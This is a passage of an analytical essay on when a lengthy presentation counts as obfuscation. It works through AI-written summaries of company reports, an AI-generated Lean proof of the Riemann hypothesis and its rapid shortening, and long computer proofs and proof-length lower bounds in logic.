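They answered that real investors have limited attention, and that the tone of the summaries explained the market's reaction better than the tone of the originals. They measured tone by counting positive and negative words, reasoning that a hurried reader might do much the same. The result suggests that a hurried reader could get the gist more accurately from the summary. It does not show that an investor who needed the terms of a loan on page 60 would find them there. The summaries saved time by being short, though their sentences were slightly harder to read than those in the originals.

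### What cheap rewriting changes

A fairer way to use a language model would be to ask it for a plain version that keeps every fact, have somebody check that version against the original, and time readers on both. This would produce an actual *m′* and measure its *r*. Checking would make up most of *k*, since drafting would take only minutes.

Producing a plain version of a report probably costs little for a company that already employs people who know the accounts. Lawyers may still want to approve each sentence, because investors can sue over a misleading summary as well as a misleading report. A company could once say that a plain version of a 23,000-word document would take weeks of rewriting, but that excuse is weaker now that many easier versions that used to be expensive to make are cheap.

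As good AI assistants spread, companies may find it easier to write plainly, but readers may have less need for them to do so. If a shareholder reads 250 words a minute, a 20,000-word discussion takes 80 minutes and a 5,000-word version takes 20, so a company that supplied the short version would save that reader an hour. If the shareholder can get a similar version from an assistant in one minute, the company's version saves only that minute.

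How much a language model helps shareholders read company reports depends on whether they can trust its output. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) points out that a model can now process a whole annual report at once and find a given footnote in seconds, but asks whether the facts it can retrieve also affect its judgment. This matters because shareholders will not ask about a footnote they don't know exists. The paper also cites an experiment by Croom (2026) in which an AI assistant increased investors' confidence in their information advantage more than it improved their judgment. The players in the laboratory game who trusted their own sums too much had a similar problem. The advantage of a company's own plain version is that people who know which footnote matters have checked it, and investors can hold them to it.

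In December 2025 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, voiced concern about "disclosure overload". Peters, who heads financial-reporting policy at the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, noted in a guest article for CFO that the institute had challenged the premise in 2013. Cutting what companies must disclose would shorten reports, but it would also remove content that investors are owed. If machines can make the full content easier to use, such cuts become harder to justify by length alone.

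## The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Researchers who study company reports have to estimate how much simpler a report could have been, because the simpler report usually doesn't exist. A recent mathematical proof does have simpler versions. On 20 November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof far too long for anyone to read, and on 25 November some of his colleagues posted two much shorter versions. We can therefore apply the cheapest-available-presentation test to the same theorem on both dates.

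The theorem is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real part and an imaginary part) and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of ½. The positions of these other zeros limit how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a smooth estimate.

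Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof also covers a generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. He released it as 175,187 files in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, with a four-page note but no paper. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) puts the total at 17,507,967 lines. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts this at about seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and reports that only one file contained comments.

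### Checked but not explained

Lean includes a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) therefore recommends also running several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner wrote one of them, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

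Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
- Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

The questions about the statement are needed because a file could otherwise define "the Riemann hypothesis" as 1 = 1 and prove that. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced on 21 November that the proof satisfied all four criteria. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted definition of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

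Some of these checks were fast once the code had compiled. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche accepted the full exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another checker took just under 28 minutes.

A receiver who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true could use the release easily, and might have found a readable paper harder to use. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also claimed to prove the generalised hypothesis. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems, which they had found with the help of AI models, as Torres notes. Nobody could settle whether the draft was correct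 by running a program on it for half an hour.

A receiver who wants to know why the hypothesis is true gets very little from such a check. A much simpler fact, that every odd square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, illustrates this. One proof goes through the cases. An odd number leaves a remainder of 1, 3, 5 or 7, and the squares of those are 1, 9, 25 and 49, which all leave 1. Lean's `decide` command can work through a list like this automatically. Another proof uses algebra. If the odd number is 2*k* + 1, its square is 4*k*(*k* + 1) + 1. Either *k* or *k* + 1 is even, so 4*k*(*k* + 1) is a multiple of 8. Lean would accept both proofs, but only the algebraic one gives a reason that a reader could reuse on another problem.

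*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The Lean community likewise certified the proof in its statement but left the explanation of its ideas to later work.

The mathematician Terence Tao had already asked, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), what happens if an AI tool produces a long, verified proof that nobody understands, including the people who prompted it. Tao divides the life of a proof into five stages: generation, verification, exposition, publication and canonicalisation. In canonicalisation, mathematicians give a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", in words that McBurnett quotes. Tao calls the work after verification *digestion* and wants mathematicians to value it more and to value being first less. On the day of Alpöge's release, Tao ranked this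 proof as the least digested of three new AI-assisted results. It had been generated and almost fully verified, but exposition had barely begun.

### Why there was no paper

Alpöge said he released only code because he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics in the proof and because a full written version would have been useless to readers. He put its length at more than 250,000 pages and said it would be inappropriate to post such a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'" (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). He said the written version's first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½.

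He also expected the proof to get much shorter, probably very soon. He thought he might have made odd choices in the argument, had not had time to look for shorter routes himself, and intended to write it up properly.

He explained the timing less clearly. The last pieces came together late on Sunday 15 November, and he asked Anthropic's leadership about announcing the result. He wrote that there was a constraint to respect, but did not say what it was or whether it delayed or hurried the release. He called the timing horrible and took sole responsibility for feeling that he could not wait longer.

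On 23 November, Alpöge admitted on X that the figure of 250,000 pages had been a "joke". According to Landymore, the true figure was 60,000. Alpöge wrote that he had known he couldn't produce anything readable, "so I went off the Lean to lengthmaxx", and added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

The word "lengthmaxx" more likely means that he calculated the number of pages from the Lean code, because that gave the biggest figure, than that he padded the proof on purpose. Jay matches the 250,000 pages with 14.7 million lines of code, or 59 lines a page, which is about as many as fit on a sheet of printed code. If so, he exaggerated the length of a document that he never released but did not pad the proof.

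His guess that most of the material was unnecessary matters more for the test, because it means he believed an easier version existed. But he doesn't seem to have known which parts were unnecessary, and without knowing that, he could not have left them out.

### Removing code and rewriting it

Other people started shortening the proof almost immediately. Files that nothing else used would have been the easiest to remove, but there weren't any. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that every file is imported by at least one other, except the file that states the final results.

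A project called rh-trim looked for unused material in the files. According to Jay, it found that the final argument took up only 6.6 percent of the proof. The rest built the tools for that argument, including a lot of established mathematics that nobody had yet put into Lean. The project automatically deleted everything the final theorems did not depend on, but this saved only about 8 percent, and the trimmed version never compiled. According to Dehaye, a larger community effort had cut the proof by a little over a fifth, to 13.7 million lines, by 26 November.

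Deleting unused code doesn't remove waste from the code that the proof uses. Suppose one file takes 400 lines to prove that a quantity is at most 10, and the only file that uses this result needs the quantity to be at most 100. If that weaker bound has a five-line proof, 395 lines are unnecessary. But the final theorem depends on all 400, so a tool that deletes unused code will keep them. Somebody has to read both files and write the five-line proof.

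On 25 November, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a rewrite that he and several colleagues had made with Claude. Jay reports that Claude wrote all of the code and documentation while the humans gave direction and advice. Sernau said he could not reveal much about the method, but that he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then packed it into definitions again. This let him simplify across files. Some parts needed completely new arguments, including one that let him drop all the material on Vandiver's conjecture, another problem in number theory.

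The rewrite has two editions, one meant to be readable and one meant to be as short as possible. The table's figure of 15 million is Sernau's own rough line count for the original, presumably excluding blank lines.

| Version | Lines of code | All lines, with comments and blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | about 15 million | 17.5 million |
| Readable edition, 25 November | about 300,000 | 478,000 |
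| Compact edition, 25 November | about 76,000 | 113,000 |

The readable edition has about 50 times less code than the original, and the compact edition has about 200 times less. With comments and blank lines included, the ratios are about 37 and 155.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that both editions prove the same five theorems as the original, with identical statements, and reports that by 26 November the compact edition had passed every check, including those by six different kernels. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while an ordinary 12-core computer can build the compact edition in an hour or two.

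### The shortest version and the easiest

The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one. The ratio is much the same when counting only code and not comments, because the readable edition uses more lines of code to do the same work.

Like the `decide` proof about odd squares, short code can be hard to follow because a single command may stand for a calculation that the reader would have to redo by hand. A very general lemma may also replace three special cases that would each have been clear on their own. The compact edition resembles minified code, though it still contains some comments. A mathematician learning the argument would presumably choose the readable edition, while someone who only wanted to check it on a small computer would choose the compact one.

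This means that length is a poor measure of extraction cost, even when every version is complete and correct. Of the three versions, the longest is the hardest for a human reader, but the shortest isn't the easiest. Someone who applied the test by looking for the shortest available proof would pick the compact edition and could end up calling the readable one obfuscating. (Nor does any general method exist for finding the shortest proof of a theorem, though that is a separate difficulty.)

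The explanations added to the readable edition have no check comparable to Lean's. Lean ignores comments, so a file can pass every test even if its comments misdescribe it. In October 2026, three researchers raised a related concern, arguing that when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, a successful check may reveal nothing about the written argument. Torres reports that they found such a mismatch in a result about fluid flow that OpenAI had announced. A reader of the 25 November edition can trust the theorems completely but, for now, has to take the explanations on Claude's authority. According to the project's own notes, no mathematician has read the whole proof and no paper accompanies it.

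Whether the three versions meet the same-content condition depends on what readers were owed. All three supply a valid proof of the theorem, but the shorter editions do not quite preserve the argument that Alpöge and Claude found, because Sernau's team replaced parts of it. Most readers would probably welcome the replacements, though a historian who wanted to know how Claude first reached the result would still need the original files.

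### Guides to the argument

With help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, AI systems from three rival companies, Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had drafted a 164-page guide by 21 November, the day after the release, and expanded it to 265 pages on 22 November. The guide covers only the original zeta function and tries to present the argument in the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes.

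The guide's second draft reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright. It works through the simplest case of the construction in full and lists the published results that the Lean proof uses. A reader who wanted a complete proof would still need the Lean code.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Naskręcki, 2026) provides an atlas of the proof. It divides the argument into 14 components, links 107 definitions and theorems to where they appear in the code, and marks which steps somebody has checked separately. It also reduces the whole proof to three steps.

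The proof first bounds certain sums over the primes. For arbitrarily large starting points *Y*, the sums stay below about √*x* for every *x* from *Y* to *Y*^1.5. (The exact bound is *x* to the power ½ + 9ε, where ε can be as small as anyone likes.) It then shows that a zero with a real part above ½ would make the sums exceed this bound. At *x* = 10²⁰, for example, √*x* is 10¹⁰, but a zero with real part 0.6 could produce sums of around 10¹², a hundred times too large. So no zero can lie to the right of the line at ½, and because the zeros are symmetrical about that line, none can lie to the left of it either.

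A mathematician can follow this outline in a few minutes. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the ceiling, which takes chains of about √*x* "theta lifts". A theta lift turns functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. The last two steps use well-understood methods. The outline therefore saves a lot of effort for someone who wants to know what kind of proof this is, but much less for someone who wants to verify the ceiling by hand.

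### The case against the first release

On 20 November, Alpöge did not have a short proof. He had, or could routinely produce, a 60,000-page written version, but readers don't seem to have lost much by his withholding it. Reading it at two minutes a page would take 2,000 hours, or about one working year, compared with about 24 working years for 17.5 million lines of code at ten seconds a line. But two minutes a page is absurdly fast for new mathematics, and the important steps are probably almost as hard to find as in the code, because the text includes explanations as trivial as that numbers other than ½ are larger or smaller than ½.

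The missing guide is harder to excuse. Rubinstein had not worked on the proof before, but produced a 164-page guide in about a day using AI systems that were also available to Alpöge. That guide alone would fail the same-content condition because it doesn't prove the main inequality. But a sender can publish a guide together with the code, so that nothing is missing, just as a credit agency can publish a plain explanation together with its formula. If *k* is two days of a mathematician's time and *r* is a week of the reader's, there is a good case that releasing the code alone was obfuscation. Comments would have taken even less work, since Claude could presumably have added a sentence to each file explaining its purpose.

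Alpöge could answer that a hasty guide might have been wrong. He admitted that he was out of his depth in parts of the argument, and readers would have given his account an authority it did not deserve. Tao's essay partly supports this answer. Tao describes current AI tools' record at exposition as mixed, and warns that an AI may polish a proof until it is easy to read but hard to learn from. But Rubinstein handled this risk by marking the guide as a draft and listing what it did not prove, and Alpöge could have done the same.

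He could also point out that the four-page note gave experts some help by identifying the older argument from which the proof descends and giving a rough timeline of the discovery. Anyone who built a guide in the following days could start from that note. But it was very condensed, and he conceded that parts of the timeline paraphrased Claude's summaries and might make no sense.

### Whether the short proof was available

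Calling the first release obfuscating because it wasn't the 76,000-line version is a much weaker charge. We now know that a small team with Claude could write that version within five days, but nobody knew that on 20 November. Alpöge expected great simplifications, but that is different from having a method that will produce a shorter proof with a known amount of work. At that point, the short proof fell between one that people could make and one that merely existed.

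The uncertainty greatly changes the expected time. Suppose *k* is two weeks. A rewriting that is sure to take five days falls well within it. One that is equally likely to take five days or a year takes about six months on average, which is far too long. The successful rewriting is evidence that the chances were good, but a sender should be judged on what was reasonable to believe at the time.

Who counts as the sender matters too. Alpöge announced the proof in his own name, and he may have had little chance of rewriting it quickly by himself. Anthropic had the staff, model and computing power that eventually produced the shorter editions. Jay remarks that outsiders struggled for tiny reductions while the company only had to approve a budget. The size of that budget is not public, so *k* for Anthropic is unknown, but the company would find it harder than Alpöge to claim that it could not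 have done the work.

Shortening the proof may not have required the resources of a large AI company. Jay quotes a developer called jychang, who was rewriting it with a single AI agent, using an OpenAI model on a $100 subscription. When Sernau's version appeared, jychang claimed to be about 70 percent finished, with 35,000 lines of Lean. The remaining 30 percent may have included the hardest parts, so this doesn't establish that $100 would have been enough.

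Without such tools, nobody could have produced the easier version. Ten people splitting the lines between them, at ten seconds a line, would need more than two years to read the original once. The same kind of AI system made it possible both to write the 17 million lines and to replace them, so anyone who can generate an enormous proof this way can probably also use the system to try to shorten it.

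### What waiting would have cost

Alpöge should not necessarily have waited for a short version, even if one had been certain to arrive in five days. Many theorems assume some form of the Riemann hypothesis. Once the checks were complete, mathematicians could drop that assumption wherever the new proof covered it, even without understanding the proof. Outsiders could also start checking and studying it immediately. By 22 November, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide that would not have existed if the files had stayed inside Anthropic.

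Early release also wasted some people's work. More than a hundred contributors were trimming the old files when the new edition replaced them. Dehaye, a mathematician who had once worked on the zeta function, had been using AI agents to build a shorter reading of the proof since 24 November, and the new edition overtook his work overnight. If Anthropic's staff had announced that they were rewriting the proof, people like Dehaye and jychang could have decided whether to carry on.

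The basic test doesn't account for delay. Going five days without any proof hurts the receiver, but that harm is separate from the effort of reading one. The simplest remedy is to let a sender release in stages. Alpöge could publish the code at once, and he or his colleagues could add easier versions as they finished them. On that standard, he was right not to hold the code back until somebody had shortened it, and the reasonable complaint is that he didn't follow it with a guide the next day. Because Rubinstein did that instead, readers lost little in practice.

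Staged release doesn't satisfy Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, two philosophers who study mathematics. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that the first release lacked something essential, because proofs have historically been intelligible and shareable. Mathematicians can in principle go through a proof themselves, so they don't have to take anyone's word that the theorem is true. On this view, people who accept a theorem only because a computer has approved it have missed what makes proofs valuable.

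Their argument is more convincing about what readers want from a proof than about trust. Nobody had to take Alpöge's word, since Sutherland gives instructions for repeating the fastest check in under four minutes on a machine with about 50 gigabytes of memory and 64 threads. Anyone who does this still trusts the computer and the checker, but mathematicians who rely on long published proofs also trust their colleagues a good deal.

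Even if insight is part of what readers were owed, the test treats the complaint about the release as one of obfuscation rather than withholding. The test compares content by what a reader with unlimited time could extract, and such a reader could presumably reconstruct the ideas from the code, since every step is there. De Toffoli and Duede describe the release as failing to provide a proof, but under the test, the problem is that its ideas are extremely hard to extract.

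### The same files on 25 November

The verdict on the original files changed on 25 November, even though the files stayed the same. Anyone who now sent a colleague only the 17.5 million lines would be obfuscating under any sensible thresholds, since sending a link to the readable edition takes no more effort and requires neither Anthropic's budget nor any knowledge of number theory. Sernau also released the new editions under a licence that lets anyone copy and change them, whereas the original had no licence.

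The compact edition would also have been obfuscating if Sernau's team had written both editions and published only that one. Human readers would have had to work through 76,000 dense lines while the team kept a more readable version to itself, much as Red Hat did with its separate patches. Because the team published both, readers could use the readable edition for study and the compact one for checking.

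The same question applies to the readable edition on a smaller scale, because its 478,000 lines are still far more than most mathematicians will read, and an ordinary paper would be much easier to use. Jay applied the original's ratio of lines to pages and estimated that the compact edition might correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. But that ratio came from Alpöge's joke, and his corrected figure of 60,000 pages gives about 310 by the same method. Neither number is a good estimate of a paper's length, since a line of the rewritten code may cover much more of the proof than a line of the original.

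No one yet knows how to write that paper quickly, either. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it will take years to distil the proof's ideas. Rubinstein has since added an outline of the shortened proof to the longer guide, but it is far from a complete exposition that other number theorists have checked. For now, Sernau's team can reasonably claim that nothing much easier with the same content is available.

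The proof's recent history gives some support to that claim. By the morning of 27 November, contributors had merged more than 2,000 further changes into the readable edition, yet it remained at about 480,000 lines, and the final result depended on only 1.5 percent fewer definitions and theorems. Dehaye thinks the effort is stuck and needs a larger step, and still doesn't find the proof elegant. The easy savings may be gone, but rh-trim had also stalled a few days earlier, after saving about 8 percent, when a version 200 times shorter was already on its way.

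## Theorems whose known proofs are all long

The code for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank by more than 99 percent in five days, so most of its length came from the way Claude had first written it. Other long proofs have stayed long for years despite attempts to shorten them. The sender of such a proof may say that the theorem requires a long one, and mathematicians have shown that this is true of some theorems in some formal languages.

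### Two colours and 7,825 numbers

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that this is impossible. The numbers from 1 upward can be coloured this way only as far as 7,824.

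A computer can check a colouring of 7,824 numbers in a second. To prove the other half of the theorem, the three researchers had to rule out every colouring of 7,825. They gave each number a variable that is true for red and false for blue, and each triple two *clauses*, which are conditions joined by "or". For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one red number and the other at least one blue. After they removed the triples that could never cause a conflict, 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses remained. A table of all possible colourings would have 2³⁷⁴⁵ rows, a number with 1,128 digits. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that no foreseeable computer could go through it.

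A *SAT solver*, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a set of clauses, avoids most of that table by working out the consequences of each choice. If 3 and 4 are both red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is also blue, 13 must be red, because 5, 12 and 13 form a triple. When a chain of these deductions forces a number to be both red and blue, the solver can discard every colouring that begins with the same choices. One program split the problem into a million cases and then into billions of smaller ones, and another showed that none of them had a valid colouring. The work took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 cores.

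The solver recorded its steps so that a separate program could check them, and the record filled almost 200 terabytes. A 2016 news report was headlined *Longest maths proof would take 10 billion years to read*. At one character a second it would take closer to six million years, still far too long for anyone to read. Heule and colleagues described proofs of this kind as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

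They also published a 68-gigabyte certificate, about 3,000 times smaller, which lists only the cases. It is easier to download but takes longer to check, because the user first has to regenerate the full proof, which adds about 13,000 processor hours to the 16,000 needed for checking. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes rebuilding the proof at 175 terabytes and expanding it to 389, because the formally verified checker needed more detail. In *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp also verified that the clauses correctly represent the original problem.

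In every valid colouring of the first 7,824 numbers, 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, while 625 and 7,800 share the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so neither colour is available for 7,825. This is only a partial explanation, because only the computer search shows that the four numbers must be coloured this way.

### A seven-page proof after ten years

Heule and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether their theorem had a human-readable proof or the enormous case analysis was the best there is. Two mathematicians answered most of that question in September 2026. *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples* (Leng, 2026) presented a short proof that ChatGPT 6.0 Astra had found. *An elementary proof of the 2-regularity of Pythagorean triples* (Wesley, 2026) then gave a different proof, seven pages long, that needs neither long computations nor advanced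 analysis.

The central idea of Leng's proof fits in a paragraph. Let *c*(*n*) be 1 if *n* is red and −1 if it is blue. If a triple *a*, *b*, *d* contains both colours, two of its members agree and the third differs, so

*c*(*a*)*c*(*b*) + *c*(*a*)*c*(*d*) + *c*(*b*)*c*(*d*) = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

In a colouring with no one-coloured triple, this sum would be −1 for every triple, so its average over any collection of triples would also be −1. Leng chooses a collection for which the average tends to a sum of squares. A sum of squares can't be −1, so no such colouring exists. Choosing the collection is most of the work and relies on earlier research, but a reader learns a single reason why every colouring must contain a one-coloured triple.

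The new theorems are about colourings of all the positive whole numbers. They imply that colouring must fail at some finite point, but only the 2016 theorem identifies that point as 7,825. A reader who needs only an answer to Graham's question can now get it in seven pages. If the reader needs the exact number, the short proofs fail the same-content condition, and the computer's case analysis still seems to be the only way to establish that number.

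Heule and colleagues weren't obfuscating in 2016. A short proof existed, but there was no known way to find it, and they openly asked whether there was one. By 2026, a sender could at least ask an AI system to look. Leng first asked one for a proof for any finite number of colours, attaching an unpublished manuscript on the problem. After ten hours without success, Leng asked instead for a new proof of the two-colour case and got one. Xiao (2026) notes in *Pythagorean pairs in boxes of prime powers* that the problem is still open for three or more colours.

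### Three pigeons and two holes

Ten years without a short proof was evidently poor evidence that none existed. To show that every proof of a theorem must be long, somebody has to rule out all the short ones. The best-known result of this kind is about the *pigeonhole principle*, the obvious fact that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot fit into *n* holes with at most one in each.

The result applies to proofs by *resolution*, a method whose only rule is that from "*x* or *P*" and "not *x* or *Q*", one can conclude "*P* or *Q*". A resolution refutation starts from a set of clauses and applies this rule until it reaches both *x* and not *x*, a contradiction.

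Take three pigeons, A, B and C, and two holes, and let A1 mean that pigeon A is in hole 1. Nine clauses state that the pigeons fit:

- Every pigeon has a hole: A1 or A2; B1 or B2; C1 or C2.
- No two pigeons share hole 1: not A1 or not B1; not A1 or not C1; not B1 or not C1.
- No two pigeons share hole 2: not A2 or not B2; not A2 or not C2; not B2 or not C2.

Ten steps refute them.

| Step | Clauses combined | Result |
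|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 or A2; not A1 or not B1 | A2 or not B1 |
| 2 | Step 1; not A2 or not C2 | not B1 or not C2 |
| 3 | Step 2; C1 or C2 | not B1 or C1 |
| 4 | Step 3; not B1 or not C1 | not B1 |
| 5–8 | The same four steps with the holes swapped | not B2 |
| 9 | Step 4; B1 or B2 | B2 |
| 10 | Step 8; step 9 | contradiction |

Steps 1 to 4 show that if B were in hole 1, A would have to be in hole 2, and no hole would be left for C.

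The number of clauses grows fairly slowly with the number of holes, from 561 for ten holes to 505,101 for a hundred. The refutations grow much faster. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that their length must increase exponentially, meaning that there is a constant *c* greater than 1 for which every resolution refutation has at least *cⁿ* steps once *n* is large enough. *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019) calls this result a breakthrough and adds that refutations of exponential length do exist, so Haken's bound has the right general form.

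Haken counts bottlenecks in the refutation. In each placement he considers, *n* of the pigeons fill the *n* holes and one is left out. For each placement, one can trace a path back through the refutation, from the final contradiction to the clause that requires a hole for the missing pigeon, using only clauses that are false for that placement. Every such path contains a bottleneck, a complicated clause that involves many pigeons at once. Each bottleneck lies on the paths of only a tiny share of the placements, so the refutation needs an enormous number of bottlenecks.

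People find the pigeonhole principle obvious because they can count. A resolution clause can only list particular pigeons and holes, so it cannot compactly express that seven of the holes are full. With 100 holes, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of full holes, and a refutation that keeps track of them is correspondingly long.

Other simple facts are also hard for resolution. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) shows this for the rule that (*x* × *y*) × *z* equals *x* × (*y* × *z*). The main ideas and core of the paper's proof came from an AI model, GPT-5.6-Sol.

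### A definition that shortens the proof

Haken's theorem no longer applies if the prover may introduce definitions, as in *extended resolution*, which lets a new variable stand for a combination of old ones. Stephen Cook used extended resolution to prove the pigeonhole principle in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of *n*.

Cook's idea is to send the last pigeon away and close the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the one that the departing pigeon has left. With three pigeons, C leaves and hole 2 closes. The new variables record whether A and B are in hole 1 after the move:

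- A′ = A1 or (A2 and C1)
- B′ = B1 or (B2 and C1)

A′ must be true, because if A was not in hole 1, it was in hole 2, so C must have been in hole 1. B′ is true for the same reason. But A′ and B′ can't both be true unless two of the original pigeons shared a hole. This reduces the case of three pigeons in two holes to two pigeons in one hole, which is an immediate contradiction.

With more pigeons, the prover repeats the move until one hole is left. According to *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (2022), each round takes on the order of *n*³ clauses, so the whole proof takes on the order of *n*⁴. Ignoring constant factors, that is 100 million clauses for 100 holes, compared with 10³⁰ sets of full holes. The same paper reduces the total to about *n*³, or a million clauses for 100 holes.

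These definitions add no new assumptions, and a reader could replace each new variable with what it stands for. But the abbreviations keep the proof short. Each one refers to three variables from the round before, so writing out a single variable after 20 rounds would take 3²⁰ occurrences of the original variables, or about 3.5 billion.

Short proofs are also possible without definitions. *Cirquent calculus deepened* (2007) cites polynomial-size proofs by Samuel Buss that do not need the extension rule, because their intermediate steps can use richer formulas than clauses. Some richer languages are still too weak. *Resolution over parities* also lets a clause state whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even. With substantial help from Claude and GPT models, Braun (2026) proved in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* that this method has no short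 refutations for a version of the principle that gives each pigeon's hole number in binary. The smallest case the bound covers has about 4.3 billion holes, and a refutation of it needs more than 10⁵⁵ lines. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026) calls Braun's result an "AI-assisted breakthrough" and the first superpolynomial bound for resolution over parities, meaning one that outgrows every fixed power of *n*.

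### Choosing the language for the test

Whether complexity is irreducible depends on the language that a presentation may use. Suppose a sender supplies an exponentially long resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle. If the receiver is a program that accepts only resolution, the proof isn't obfuscating, because no acceptable proof is much easier. If the receiver is a person, the same proof is obfuscating, because the sender could have written a one-sentence counting argument.

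Someone has to specify what the receiver can read before the cheapest-available-presentation test is applied, and it should not be the sender. Otherwise the sender could excuse almost any long proof by choosing a language too weak to express a shorter one.

Readers can also learn a new language, but the time this takes counts toward the effort of extracting the argument. If a proof takes 40 hours to read in familiar notation and five hours in a new notation that takes two hours to learn, the new notation saves the reader 33 hours. It might save nothing on a proof that takes only six hours to read in familiar notation.

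The 200-terabyte proof shows that a strong language does not guarantee short proofs. Heule and colleagues point out that the proof's format is about as powerful as extended resolution, so it allowed definitions like Cook's. Nobody has proved that the file had to be nearly that long, even in that format.

### Shorter proofs from stronger axioms

A sender can also shorten a proof by assuming more. In 1936, Kurt Gödel announced that for some theorems this shortens the proof by an almost unimaginable amount. One example uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a sentence, *G*, that refers to itself:

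*G*: Peano arithmetic has no proof of *G* with fewer than a googolplex of symbols.

*G* is the statement that *G* itself has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex of symbols (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). If such a short proof existed, *G* would be false, and checking the proof inside Peano arithmetic would yield a proof that *G* is false. Peano arithmetic would then prove both *G* and its negation. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, *G* is true and has no short proof there.

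*G* does have a long proof in Peano arithmetic, which checks every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirms that none of them proves *G*. Adding an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent allows a vastly shorter proof, which formalises the argument in the previous paragraph.

The general theorem is that no computable function limits how much a new axiom can shorten proofs. Suppose the old axioms cannot prove some statement *A*, and we add *A* as an axiom. Suppose also that some computable function *f* did limit the saving, so that any theorem of the old system with a proof of length *L* in the new one had a proof of length at most *f*(*L*) in the old one. The contradiction comes in three steps:

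1. For any sentence *φ*, the new system has a very short proof of "*A* or *φ*", since *A* is an axiom.
2. If the old system could prove "*A* or *φ*" at all, it would have a proof no longer than a limit we could calculate. A computer could try every proof up to that limit and find out.
3. But the old system proves "*A* or *φ*" exactly when *φ* follows from the old axioms plus the denial of *A*. No program can decide that for every *φ* when the axioms include basic arithmetic.

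So no such *f* exists. Even if the shortest proof from one set of axioms is very long, that alone does not show that a proof from stronger axioms would be long.

The receiver has to accept the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, though. Most mathematicians believe it, and for them the short proof of *G* settles whether *G* is true. The short proof would fail the same-content condition for a logician who wants to know what the original axioms can prove, because it doesn't show that *G* follows from Peano arithmetic alone.

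*G* is an artificial sentence, so it doesn't show that ordinary long theorems would benefit in the same way. Heule and colleagues raised a related possibility about Pythagorean triples. Colouring may eventually fail for every number of colours, but each number may need its own case analysis, and these analyses may grow so quickly that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove the general statement.

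### Why short proofs are hard to find

Even with the language and axioms fixed, a short proof may exist that the sender cannot find. Given one proof, a computer could in principle find the shortest by checking every shorter text, but with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 characters, too many to check in practice. For the shortest description of a piece of data, no such procedure is possible even in principle.

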